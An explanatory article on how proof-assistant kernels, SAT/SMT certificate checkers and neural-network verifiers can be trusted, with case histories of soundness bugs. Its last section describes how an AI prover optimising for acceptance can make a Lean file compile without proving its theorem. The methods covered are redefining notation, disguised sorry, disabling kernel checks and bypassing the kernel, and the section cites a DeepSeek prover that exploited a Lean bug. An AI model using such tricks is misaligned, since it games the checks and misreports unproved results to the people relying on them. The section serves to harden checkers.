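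The declared type is `5 ≤ 2 + 3` and the inferred type is `5 ≤ 5`. These expressions differ, so the kernel has to compute to check whether they are equal. Lean defines natural numbers by counting up from zero, and addition by the two equations a + 0 = a and a + (n + 1) = (a + n) + 1. Applying the second equation three times and the first once turns 2 + 3 into 5, and the kernel accepts the theorem. Adding a million this way would take a million steps, so Lean's kernel has fast built-in versions of about fifteen operations on natural numbers.

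Comparing types is the most intricate part of ordinary checking. *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro's account of his second checker for Lean, describes the order in which the kernel does this. The kernel starts with the quickest tests, checking whether the two expressions occupy the same place in memory or whether an earlier comparison found them equal. If both expressions apply the same function, it compares the inputs before unfolding any definitions. Two proofs of the same proposition always count as equal. If no method establishes equality, the kernel reports failure even though the expressions may be equal, so an author may have to rewrite a valid proof. The shortcuts are necessary because the worst-case amount of computation is, in Carneiro's phrase, "galactically large". In a 2023 test that he described in the chat about *Lean4Lean*, checking one lemma from algebraic topology took the kernel 9.4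 seconds and required it to infer the types of more than a million subexpressions.

Some declarations introduce new types. An inductive type lists the ways of constructing its values: a natural number, for instance, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel has to reject lists that would make the logic inconsistent, such as this one:

```
inductive Bad where
  | mk : (Bad → False) → Bad
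```

A value of `Bad` would contain a function that turns any value of `Bad` into a proof of `False`. Let `f` be the function that takes a value `mk g` and applies `g` to `mk g`. Then `f` also turns any value of `Bad` into a proof of `False`, so `mk f` is a value of `Bad`, and `f (mk f)` proves `False`. The kernel prevents this by forbidding a type from appearing as the input of a function inside its own definition. Once a definition passes, the kernel generates a recursor, the function that lets users define functions by recursion on the new type and prove statements about it by induction.

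An axiom has a type but no value, so the kernel can check only that its statement is well formed. It adds the axiom to the environment even if the statement is `False`. `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on by following references back from the theorem.

### Where kernel bugs have occurred

The rules for variables, functions and application are short, and logicians have studied them for decades. *Lean4Lean* fits Lean's thirteen rules for typing and equality on a single page. The last rule lets the environment supply extra equations, which is how inductive types enter the theory. Carneiro says he has not yet determined exactly which equations a valid inductive definition may add, and he describes this as a known gap.

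Several of Lean's recent bugs also involved inductive types. A definition is nested if the new type appears inside another type, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. The kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that if the outer type had a parameter that none of its constructors used, that parameter was missing from the auxiliary type and so was not type-checked. This flaw allowed the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's ordinary front end checks the same parameters, so only a program that sent a definition straight to the kernel could exploit the flaw. The developers had a fix within an hour of the report. A further release on 21 August tightened the rules for how a type may refer to itself, because the kernel did not check every place where a forbidden reference could appear (Lean, 2026).

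Universe levels are a second source of trouble. If the type of all types were a member of itself, the logic would be inconsistent, so Lean and Rocq arrange types in an infinite hierarchy of universes, each belonging to the next. The kernel has to compare levels that contain variables, such as max(u, v + 1). Carneiro found a bug in Lean's handling of these variables when he tried and failed to prove part of the checker correct. To save time, Lean stored facts about each expression in a fixed number of bits, including whether it contained a variable. An expression nested about 16.8 million deep overflowed this space. The code printed an error message but continued with the value zero, which meant that the expression had no variables. A proof could then substitute different levels for a variable that Lean had overlooked, and conclude that the lowest two universes are equal. The lowest contains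 the propositions and the next contains types like `Nat`. If the two were equal, 0 and 1 could be proofs of the same proposition, and Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal.

Built-in arithmetic is safe only if the fast version agrees with the definition. Lean4Lean checks that whatever a file calls `Nat.add` satisfies the two equations for addition. Lean's own kernel doesn't check this. Carneiro calls that technically unsound, but exploiting it would require replacing Lean's basic library, which Lean doesn't support. Rocq's kernel has a virtual machine for fast evaluation, which once confused two constructors of the same type if the type had more than 256 of them, because a number overflowed. Lean can also compile a definition, run it and accept the answer. Carneiro calls this feature "unsound by design" because users can attach arbitrary C code to a definition, and Mathlib avoids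 it.

Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records a kernel bug caused by caching. The kernel stores the results of earlier comparisons and looks them up by hash, a short number computed from each expression. When carefully chosen expressions had colliding hashes, a comparison that should have failed could succeed. The kernel then built a faulty recursor for a new type. The test uses that recursor to derive a proposition with two distinguishable proofs, which contradicts the rule that all proofs of a proposition are equal. Rechecking the exported proof with the same kernel did not catch the error, because the kernel rebuilt the same faulty recursor. Checkers that independently constructed the recursor rejected the file.

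Rocq's kernel also checks some things that Lean leaves to code outside the kernel, such as whether recursive functions terminate. A function with f(n) = f(n) + 1 never returns a value, and if it were treated as an ordinary function, subtracting f(n) from both sides would prove that 0 = 1. Rocq accepts a recursive function only if each recursive call is on a smaller part of the input, and the code that decides what counts as smaller has been wrong more than once. In 2013, users discovered that it accepted a function that was inconsistent with `propext`, a standard axiom in Lean and a common assumption in Rocq. Lean's front end instead translates recursive functions into recursors, which always terminate on concrete input, and Lean's kernel only has to check the result. Rocq's kernel also includes a module system, which lets users write a theory with parameters and fill them in later. At one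 point the kernel failed to record universe constraints when a user filled in a parameter.

### Sizes and track records

The five best-known kernels differ greatly in size. The line counts below are rough and exclude the compilers and arithmetic libraries the kernels depend on.

| Kernel | Approximate size | What the kernel handles itself | Computation in the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath | A few hundred lines in the most compact checkers | Substitution; the input file supplies the axioms of the logic | None beyond substitution |
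| HOL Light | 500 lines of OCaml | Ten inference rules, definitions of constants and simple new types | Little beyond applying a function to its argument |
| Isabelle | Several thousand lines of Standard ML | A general framework for logics, with type classes and overloading | Simplifying function applications and matching expressions |
| Lean | Several thousand lines of C++ | Universes, inductive types, quotients | Full evaluation, with built-in arithmetic |
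| Rocq | Tens of thousands of lines of OCaml and C | Universes, inductive types, recursive functions, modules | Full evaluation, with a virtual machine and built-in numbers |

Rocq's developers publish a list of the critical bugs they have fixed, with the versions affected, who found each bug and how likely a user is to run into it by accident. The list includes bugs in typing, modules, universes and the evaluation machinery. In 2020, the MetaRocq team, which works on verifying Rocq's kernel, put the historical average at about one critical bug a year.

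According to *Lean4Lean*, Lean's designers had the Rocq reports in mind when they aimed for a smaller kernel. At first this worked, and nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. For Lean 4, the developers kept the C++ kernel but added fast arithmetic, nested inductive types and a quicter way to extract the fields of a data structure. Soundness bugs followed, and the developers have fixed at least three since July 2026, including one on 22 July (Lean, 2026). Exploiting that bug required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where the program could have fooled Lean by cruder means.

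These counts depend on how hard people look for bugs as well as on how many exist, and by 2026 people were using AI models to search for kernel bugs. Rocq's list is long partly because its developers keep it carefully.

A kernel with simple inference rules can also mishandle definitions. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle accepted two definitions that together form a contradiction. The first defines a type T whose members are the truth value True and a constant c, a truth value not yet defined. The second defines c as the statement "T has two different members". If c is true, T has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, T has two members, so c is true. Isabelle's check for circular definitions missed circles that ran through a type. The developers fixed this in the next release.

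### Paulson's objection to rich kernels

Paulson used the false Collatz disproof to criticise the design of Lean's kernel. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a July 2026 post on his blog Machine Logic, he said he was not gloating and that soundness bugs had turned up in Isabelle too. But he questioned why inductive types and recursive functions need to be in a kernel.

HOL Light and Isabelle do not build inductive types into the kernel. When a user defines a type of trees, a program outside the kernel builds it from existing types and proves that it has the expected properties. The user gets much the same result as in Lean, including an induction principle. If the program mishandles a nested definition, one of its proofs fails and the user gets an error message, whereas the same kind of mistake in Lean produced a proof of `False`. Paulson connects this difference in kernel design to stored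 proofs, since the systems that keep proof terms are also the ones that put all this machinery into the kernel.

If a kernel can compute, a proof can leave the computation out, so the stored term stays short. HOL Light's kernel can do almost no computation, so a tactic has to break every calculation into inference steps. This is manageable if the system discards the steps, but storing them takes a lot of space. Users of Lean and Rocq also write programs in the same language as their proofs and want to run both, which is easier if recursive functions are a basic part of the logic. Lean's types can also depend on values, as in a type of lists of length n, which simple HOL types cannot express directly.

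The alternative also takes a lot of work. Paulson's page, *Papers on (Co)Induction and (Co)Recursion*, says that deriving recursion from basic logical principles is "surprisingly difficult", and that proof assistants had only recently begun to support recursive definitions well enough for ordinary functional programming. Users still need the code that supports these definitions to work, even if its failures can't produce a false theorem.

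Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, did not reply to Paulson directly, but in his postmortem he calls the July flaw an implementation bug and "not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". That description is fair, but it doesn't answer Paulson's objection, which is about how much code can cause a false acceptance. A larger kernel has more room for implementation bugs. A better defence is that a kernel could be smaller and still support stored proofs and fast arithmetic. Metamath stores every proof and has a tiny kernel. Lean already translates recursive functions outside the kernel, and its developers have discussed doing the same for nested inductive types, with the kernel checking the translation instead of carrying it out. Paulson's criticism is strongest against the parts that could be moved out of the kernel, and one of those parts contained the flaw behind the Collatz disproof.

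### Proving a checker correct

A kernel that is too complex to check by eye might still be proved correct. Someone first has to write down its logic precisely enough to prove things about it, which is more than users normally need. When Shanabrook (2023) asked Lean's developers about writing a new checker in *Implementing independent kernel*, one of them, Sebastian Ullrich, pointed him to two theses that gave the rules of the type system. Neither explained how to implement the rules, so Ullrich said that Shanabrook would also have to consult the C++ code.

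Once the rules are written down, there are two things to prove. Carneiro stated them for Lean in the 2023 chat: everything the kernel accepts follows from the rules, and the rules have a model, so `False` does not follow from them. A model interprets each type as a set and each proposition as true or false, so that every rule derives only truths from truths. Carneiro said he was more worried about the kernel departing from the rules than about the rules themselves, because a large program leaves a lot of room for trivial errors. Together, the two results show that the checker's source code is sound. For the running program to be sound as well, a verified compiler must translate the source code into machine code.

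#### Candle

Candle, a version of HOL Light completed in 2022, has a proof covering all of these steps. It helped that HOL Light's logic is very small. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, had already verified an implementation of a HOL kernel within HOL itself. Ramana Kumar and colleagues then gave the logic a formal meaning in terms of sets, including its rules for definitions and HOL Light's three axioms, and proved a kernel sound. They wrote that kernel in CakeML, a language related to ML whose compiler is proved to produce machine code that behaves like the source program.

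In an LCF-style system, users run their own tactics in the same program as the kernel, so a correct kernel is not enough. Candle therefore comes with a proof that no user code can obtain a `thm` that the kernel didn't create. The final result is that every fact the machine code exports as a theorem is valid in higher-order logic. This rules out tricks like renaming a constant in a finished theorem.

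Readers must still trust the formal description of the processor and of the operating system's behaviour, the hardware itself, the assumption that a suitable universe of sets exists, and HOL4, the proof assistant used for the work. They must also understand the statement of each theorem. The main drawback was the time the work took, since the verified kernel dates from around 2014 and the complete prover from eight years later. Candle can run proofs written for HOL Light, but a Lean proof would first need translating into a different logic.

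Kumar also found the July bug in Lean. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he published the false Collatz proof as part of launching his company, which uses Candle. He therefore had a commercial reason to publicise a flaw in a competitor, but anyone could confirm the flaw by running the file.

#### MetaRocq

Matthieu Sozeau and his colleagues on the MetaRocq team wrote a formal specification of Rocq's core logic in Rocq, along with a new type checker. They proved that the checker accepts only what is well typed according to the specification, and later that it accepts everything that is well typed. Users can extract the checker as an ordinary program, and the team verified the extraction step that removes types and proofs. Rocq's logic is far richer than HOL, and the team did not attempt to prove all of it consistent.

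The proof assumes that computation in the logic always terminates, which implies that the logic is consistent. Sozeau and colleagues described the result as a move from a trusted code base to a trusted theory base. Readers no longer have to trust the checker's thousands of lines of source code. They still have to trust a much shorter specification, the assumption about termination, the Rocq installation that checked the proof, and the compiler for the extracted program. The 2020 version left out the module system and one of Rocq's treatments of universes, two parts of the kernel with bugs on the published list. Rocq still runs the unverified OCaml kernel, but the project has helped that kernel too. *Lean4Lean* mentions that the attempt to prove a seemingly harmless property about unused variables exposed a bug in Rocq.

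#### Lean4Lean

Carneiro wrote his checker for Lean in Lean so that he could prove things about it in the same language. It closely follows the C++ kernel, performing the same operations in the same order. As a result, most of the bugs and oddities he finds are in the C++ kernel too, and he hopes that proofs about his version will count as strong evidence that the original is correct. However, they are not proofs about the C++ code, which Lean users run by default.

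Carneiro has proved the main body of the type checker correct for a fixed environment. Four central functions, including those that infer types and compare expressions, meet their specifications if certain conjectures about the logic hold. The proof does not yet cover inductive types, the extraction of fields from data structures, or the function that adds a new declaration to the environment. Carneiro considers the last the most significant gap, because a kernel is unusable without it. The gaps also include the code behind the Collatz disproof, so the current verification would not have caught that bug.

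One of the conjectures is that an expression has only one type, up to equality by computation. Carneiro published this as a theorem in his earlier work on Lean's type theory, but later found an error in a supporting lemma. His argument sorted typing facts into numbered layers and relied on a substitution involving layers i and j staying within the higher of the two, but the result can land in layer i + j. He still believes the conjecture, and says Lean's consistency doesn't depend on it because there are ways to construct a model without it. But the proof that the checker works does need the conjecture in some form.

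Lean's developers fixed the bit-overflow bug by making the program crash when the overflow occurs. That protects users, but the definition visible inside Lean still describes a number that can't exceed a fixed limit, while the correct number could be arbitrarily large. Carneiro's proof therefore relies for now on an assumption he acknowledges is unsound, although no running program can reach a case where it fails.

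Lean4Lean is fast enough for regular use. It checks all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the C++ kernel. In October 2023, an early version was still running on Mathlib after eight hours, while the C++ kernel had finished in 21 minutes. Carneiro later fixed a fault in Lean4Lean's cache and several other performance problems.

#### Metamath Zero

Carneiro's earlier project, Metamath Zero, instead makes the checker as simple as possible before verifying it. Like Metamath, it relies on substitution, but it separates each development into two files. One contains the axioms, definitions and theorem statements in human-readable form, and the other contains the proofs in a compact binary format. Because the proof file includes every step, checking time grows roughly in proportion to the file's length. In 2020, Carneiro reported checking Metamath's main library, which builds a large body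 of mathematics from set theory, in under 200 milliseconds.

His goal was to have Metamath Zero check a proof about its own executable, down to the individual machine instructions, so that larger proof assistants could use it as a foundation. He had written the specification of the checker and of the processor by then, but the complete proof was still a plan. Even with that proof, people would still have to trust the processor model and read the statement file. Using Lean or Rocq proofs in so small a system also requires translating them and writing out, step by step, every computation that a richer kernel does automatically.

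### The assumption that remains

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A proof in Lean that everything derivable by Lean's rules is true would include a proof that `False` is not derivable, which means that Lean is consistent. Such a proof can therefore exist only if Lean is inconsistent, and it would then be worthless because an inconsistent system can prove anything.

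The theorem allows a proof in Lean that a checker follows Lean's rules, but a proof that the rules themselves are consistent has to start from a stronger assumption. Candle's proof assumes a universe of sets that HOL cannot prove to exist, and MetaRocq's assumes termination. Carneiro showed earlier that Lean 3's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory is consistent together with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove they exist. His proof does not apply directly to Lean 4, because nested inductive types and a new rule about when two data structures are equal changed the logic. Ullrich's thesis deals with some of these changes.

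A further problem is that Lean's computations do not always terminate. Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel constructed an expression that a checker following Lean's rules can keep simplifying forever. Lean4Lean therefore stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls that don't work on a smaller part of the input. This limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib, and it lets Carneiro prove that the checker always terminates without having to prove anything about the logic. However, the checker might reject a valid proof that needs more calls.

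Few mathematicians expect set theory to turn out inconsistent, and every kernel bug described above came from a program or a definition mechanism. A more practical concern is the proof assistant that checks the correctness proof. If Lean's kernel has a soundness bug, it could in principle accept a faulty proof about Lean4Lean. Candle's correctness proof reduced this risk because it was checked in HOL4, which shares no code with Candle.

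## Checkable certificates from SAT solvers and neural network verifiers

Much automated reasoning happens outside proof assistants, in solvers that search for an answer on their own. A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables are each true or false and looks for values that make the formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to look for faults in chip and software designs, and mathematicians use them on problems with a finite but enormous number of cases. Fast solvers are large, heavily optimised programs that would be much harder to prove correct than a small kernel, so their users instead ask for evidence with each answer.

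If the solver finds a solution, anyone can check it by substituting it into the formula. A result that no solution exists is harder to check because it covers every assignment, and a formula with 100 variables has more than 10³⁰ of them. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* points out that many security analyses state their strongest results in this form, for example that no attack on a protocol exists. If the solver wrongly reports that there is no solution, the result looks the same as a successful analysis. The solver therefore has to supply a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a simpler program can check.

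### A certificate for four clauses

SAT solvers work on lists of clauses. A clause joins variables or negated variables with "or", and a solution has to satisfy every clause in the list. Here are four clauses that have no solution:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The checker uses unit propagation, the rule that if all parts of a clause but one are false, the remaining part must be true. To show that x must be true, it assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes both parts of clause 2 false. So the assumption was wrong, and the checker adds "x" to the list as clause 5. With x true, clause 3 forces y to be true, and both parts of clause 4 are false. This time the checker assumed nothing, so the original clauses contradict each other. Certificates record this last step as the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy.

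DRAT, the format that SAT solvers have supported most widely, lists only the new clauses. With x as variable 1 and a 0 marking the end of each clause, the certificate is:

```
1 0
0
```

The checker has to work out for itself which earlier clauses lead to each contradiction. That is easy with four clauses but slow with millions. LRAT adds the missing information as hints:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
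```

In the first line, clause 5 consists of variable 1 and follows from clauses 1 and 2, used in that order. In the second line, clause 6 is empty and follows from clauses 5, 3 and 4. An LRAT checker looks up the listed clauses, so it doesn't need to search.

Both formats let the solver delete clauses it no longer needs, which saves memory. They also let the solver add a clause that does not follow from the earlier ones, as long as this cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. A solver can introduce a new variable this way as an abbreviation for a longer expression.

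### Moving the work to the solver

The earliest certificates recorded every inference. According to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT*, entrants had shown no interest in producing them because they were complicated to generate and took up too much space. DRAT was popular because a solver could write down each clause as it learned it, leaving the difficult computation to the checker.

*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT and put a third program between the solver and the final checker. This program reads the DRAT file, finds the clauses that justify each step and writes them out as hints. Nobody has to trust it, because a wrong hint makes the final check fail. It can also turn an incorrect certificate into a correct one if it finds a valid argument.

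The solver CaDiCaL can now write the hints itself. *Happy Ending* (2024) used this to prove that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with no other point inside. CaDiCaL sent its LRAT output straight to a verified checker, which checked each step as the solver produced it, so nobody needed to store the huge files. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) notes that checking LRAT certificates has become faster than solving the problems with CaDiCaL.

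The certificate shows only that a particular list of clauses has no solution. The hexagon proof also had to show that the clauses described the geometry correctly after several optimisations, and that the separate cases given to the solver covered every possibility. *Happy Ending* checked both in additional steps.

### Verified checkers and faulty ones

An LRAT checker is simple enough that people can prove it correct. The checker for the hexagon proof, cake_lpr, was written in CakeML, so its correctness proof also covers the machine code. GRAT, another verified checker, uses its own similar format.

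Unverified checkers can fail even though their task is simple. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* found that lrat-check accepted a final step whose hints led to no contradiction. It would therefore accept a proof that the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or x₂" have no solution, although making x₂ true satisfies both. Someone had already reported this fault to the maintainers and proposed a fix. Another widely used checker, drat-trim, interpreted numbers with a leading zero as octal. It read −010 as −8, so it found a false contradiction between "x₈" and "not x₁₀" when the second clause was written as −010. This kind of mistake causes a false acceptance if drat-trim's verdict is final, but at worst prevents a proof from being verified if drat-trim only prepares hints for a verified checker.

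The SAT Competition, an annual comparison of solvers, made certificates standard practice. It has required them in the tracks for unsolvable formulas since 2013 and, as Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues note, throughout its main track since 2016. The organisers report that the 2025 main track had 400 problems and 26 sequential solvers, and that entrants chose among several verified checkers. The competition's *Output Format* lists the same choice for 2026: cake_lpr, GRAT, or VeriPB, which has a verified counterpart called CakePB.

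### Sizes and checking times

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced the most famous large certificate, which came to about 200 terabytes. It proves that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured either red or blue, some Pythagorean triple (whole numbers with a² + b² = c²) has all three numbers in the same colour.

Certificates for competition problems are smaller but growing. In 2014 the certificates from a few runs exceeded the 100 gigabytes of storage on the competition's machines. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, write that the largest certificates at recent competitions are approaching a terabyte. No format is likely to remove this problem, because if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, some formulas will need certificates that grow exponentially with the size of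 the formula.

A laptop can check more typical certificates. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* checked 206 LRAT certificates of up to 4.6 gigabytes each, 21 gigabytes in total, on a MacBook. Its verified checker, written in Rust, was as fast as the fastest unverified checker on one processor thread and took 38% of that checker's time on eight threads. Threads can check different steps without waiting for earlier checks to finish, because each ordinary step depends only on which clauses came before it. On certificates of up to 150 megabytes, the new checker was about eight times faster than cake_lpr. But its users have to trust the Rust compiler, while cake_lpr doesn't require trust in any compiler.

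Verified checking also works for solvers that run on many machines and share the clauses they learn. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) announces the first verified checker that keeps up with such a solver in real time, and reports that verification increases running time by less than 20% compared with unverified real-time checking.

### SMT solvers

SMT solvers, which program verifiers rely on heavily, combine a SAT solver with procedures for arithmetic and other theories. Their certificates have to justify more kinds of reasoning than SAT certificates do, including the rewriting a solver does before the search begins and every fact a theory procedure contributes.

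For linear arithmetic, certificates can be based on Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by suitable non-negative numbers and adding them up gives an obvious falsehood. For example, x ≤ y, y ≤ z − 1 and z ≤ x can't all be true. Multiplying each by 1 and adding them gives x + y + z ≤ x + y + z − 1, or 0 ≤ −1. The multipliers are the certificate, and checking them takes only a little arithmetic.

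Other theories are harder, and SMT certificates are well behind SAT certificates. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes the existing checkers as either unverified, with some steps skipped, or limited to part of what a solver does. None of the five tracks in the 2026 rules of SMT-COMP, the solvers' annual competition, is for proofs of unsatisfiability. Yet SMT needs certificates more than SAT does, because z3, the solver behind many program verifiers, has had dozens of soundness bugs. In one recent case, z3 reported that there is no set B of numbers from 0 to 3 that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four members, although {0, 1, 2, 3} is such a set.

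*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* also describes a version of z3 that writes certificates, and verified checkers for them. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 answers that the program verifier Verus had needed for 20 pieces of Rust code. This took about as long as Verus had taken, which is fast enough to make certificates practical for a real program verifier. The test doesn't show how well certificates would cover other people's code, because the 20 pieces were the project's own examples and checkers, and the certificate format was designed around what they required.

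A certificate can also be valid but for the wrong problem. This risk is greater with SMT because the input can contain commands as well as formulas. The solver Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it could report a contradiction that depended on a withdrawn assumption and produce a valid certificate for it. A verified LRAT checker accepted such a certificate. To prevent this, the checker has to read the original input itself.

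### Proving that no small change alters a network's output

Developers of neural networks sometimes want to make similar claims about every possible input. A typical claim is that an image classifier gives a photograph the same label after any alteration that changes no pixel by more than a small amount ε. Testing can disprove this claim but can't prove it, because there are too many altered images to try. A neural network verifier looks for a counterexample and tries to prove that none exists.

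Suppose a network has one input x and two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and outputs y = a + b. The function max(0, ·), called ReLU, is common in real networks. The claim is that y stays below 1.5 when x is within ε = 1 of zero.

Many verifiers first search for a counterexample by repeatedly adjusting the input to push the output toward violating the claim. If that fails, they calculate bounds layer by layer. Here a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the claim because it doesn't account for the fact that a and b can't both be positive. The verifier therefore splits the problem in two. If x ≥ 0, then a = x and b = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then y = −x, which is also at most 1, so the claim holds in both cases.

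This method is called branch and bound. A large network may need many splits, and in the worst case each additional neuron doubles the number of cases. The program α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition in 2025 and 2026, computes tight bounds quickly on graphics processors, so it needs fewer splits.

### Certificates from Marabou

The verifier Marabou can record its search as a tree. Each branching point is a split, and each end point, or leaf, contains multipliers in the style of Farkas' lemma. In the example, the leaf for x ≥ 0 has the equations y − a − b = 0, a − x = 0 and b = 0. Multiplying each by 1 and adding them gives y − x = 0. A counterexample would need y ≥ 1.5, and x is at most 1, so y − x would be at least 0.5, not 0. The other leaf works the same way. A checker has to redo the arithmetic at each leaf and confirm that the splits cover every case.

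*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes the first version. In its evaluation, checking failed at 77 leaves, where the multipliers did not give a contradiction, probably because of rounding errors. The paper concludes that Marabou's final answers were still correct. The certificates don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before recording starts, so users must trust that code.

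People who rely on these certificates also have to trust the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that itself uses rounded arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents an alternative written in Imandra, a programming language and proof assistant, so that people can prove the checker sound.

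*Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that certificates worked with only some of Marabou's features. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), recording a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network, because the certificate grows with the number of splits.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Even a perfect checker can accept a proof of a claim that is false for the deployed network, because most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. A network that adds 16,777,216 to an input between 0 and 1 and then subtracts it should return the input, but the running program returns 0.

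Researchers have exploited this in two ways. They have built networks whose behaviour depends on such a calculation, so that a verifier proves a property that the running network violates. They have also taken ordinary networks, searched at the edge of the range a verifier had approved, and found inputs that the running network misclassified. The first kind of failure is more serious because whoever supplies the network can choose how large the error is, while the second usually involves tiny margins.

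Using exact arithmetic in the checker makes the proof about real numbers more reliable, but the proof still doesn't cover the rounded network. A verifier can instead allow for rounding by slightly lowering every lower bound and raising every upper bound. PyRAT's developers say the verifier's results are sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they make no such claim for graphics processors.

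Rounding can also make counterexamples unreliable. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the same counterexample sometimes gave different outputs on different hardware, so it could violate the property on one machine and not on another. They scored the competition twice. They counted 62 incorrect results in the main track when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly. Allowing an error of one millionth let them accept more counterexamples and raised the count to 495, mostly from SobolBox, which judges that a property holds by sampling inputs and so can't prove it.

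The larger count isn't necessarily more accurate, since a tolerance changes the property being checked and can make a true property look false. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a compromise in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly, and a fixed software version computes the output. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that said the property holds.

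### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

One way to catch a faulty verifier that doesn't produce certificates is to give it a false claim that looks true. *SoundnessBench* (2024) does this with 26 networks containing 206 hidden counterexamples. Its developers trained each network to give wrong answers on a few chosen inputs and robust, correct answers almost everywhere else. The usual quick attacks then find no counterexamples, so the verifier has to attempt a proof, and it has a bug if it reports finding one.

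The 2026 competition included 60 problems of this kind. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, proved 14 properties, found counterexamples to 45 and received one penalty. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. These may reflect missing or invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs, because the published tables count either as an incorrect result. A new tool called Agate had the competition's highest error count, 955, which is ambiguous for the same reason. Its developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted the tool's counterexamples.

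Another benchmark converts SAT problems into networks. Each input stands for a variable, one output shows whether the clauses hold, and a second output rules out inputs other than 0 and 1. The organisers know in advance which half of the 100 formulas have a solution, and therefore which networks have a counterexample. Tests like these can expose a bug, but a verifier that passes them may still be wrong on other networks.

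### Certificates and network sizes in the competitions

Neither competition required a tool to provide a certificate when it reported that a property holds. The 2025 and 2026 reports both describe this as "a longer term goal". In 2026, α,β-CROWN reported 1,982 properties as proved in the main track. If one of those claims was false, the organisers would have noticed only if another tool had found a valid counterexample. Comparing tools in this way is a form of diverse checking, but it is weak for hard problems, where every tool may miss the same counterexample.

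The lack of certificates is more noticeable with Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, because its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and had no incorrect results. That record is impressive, but a certificate for each result would let users rely on the result without trusting code that an AI system wrote.

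A network's size alone poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. One benchmark contains networks rewritten to be harder to verify while computing exactly the same function. In a separate test of six image classifiers trained to be robust, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 properties within 1,000 seconds each.

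Language models appear in the competition only indirectly. One benchmark concerns chatbots that should recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, or when a medical question is risky. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The verifiers examine only this small network, so they can prove that it classifies every point in a certain region correctly, but not that the language model will place every rewording of a sentence inside that region.

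## Checking proofs from an untrusted or adversarial author

A Lean proof is a program, unlike a SAT certificate, which is a list of numbers that a checker only has to read. Lean runs parts of the proof file while compiling it, because tactics are programs and authors can write their own. An author that optimises for acceptance, such as a model trained by reinforcement learning, can therefore interfere with the compilation as well as get the mathematics wrong.

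### How a file can compile without proving its theorem

A Lean file can change what its own theorem statement means. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) gives a tiny file that makes the plus sign stand for multiplication, so that "1 + 0 = 0" becomes true. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, the axiom list shows nothing unusual, and Lean still displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

A file can also assume what it was supposed to prove, through a new axiom or through `sorry`. Searching the text for `sorry` is not enough, because Lean has synonyms for it, which Rute says have surprised some AI developers. Other files avoid the kernel, either by using a debugging option that switches kernel checking off or by running a program that adds a theorem to the environment without submitting it to the kernel. A proof can also rely on the output of compiled code, which the kernel does not check. The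 file's programs run with the user's permissions, so they can alter other files on the computer, including Lean itself.

A model can find such a weakness without elaborate programming. In 2025, proofs by the AI model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 triggered a bug in Lean using only ordinary tactics. Lean left the theorem out of the environment, so the kernel had nothing to reject. GasStationManager, the pseudonymous developer of the checking tool SafeVerify, argued in Rute's thread that a model that finds such a flaw in training will keep using it. Another participant, Chris Bailey, noted that DeepSeek's model had apparently not used the trick everywhere, although it always worked. The case shows that a model can find a flaw in a checker during training, but not how far the flaw distorted the model.

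### Rechecking the compiled files

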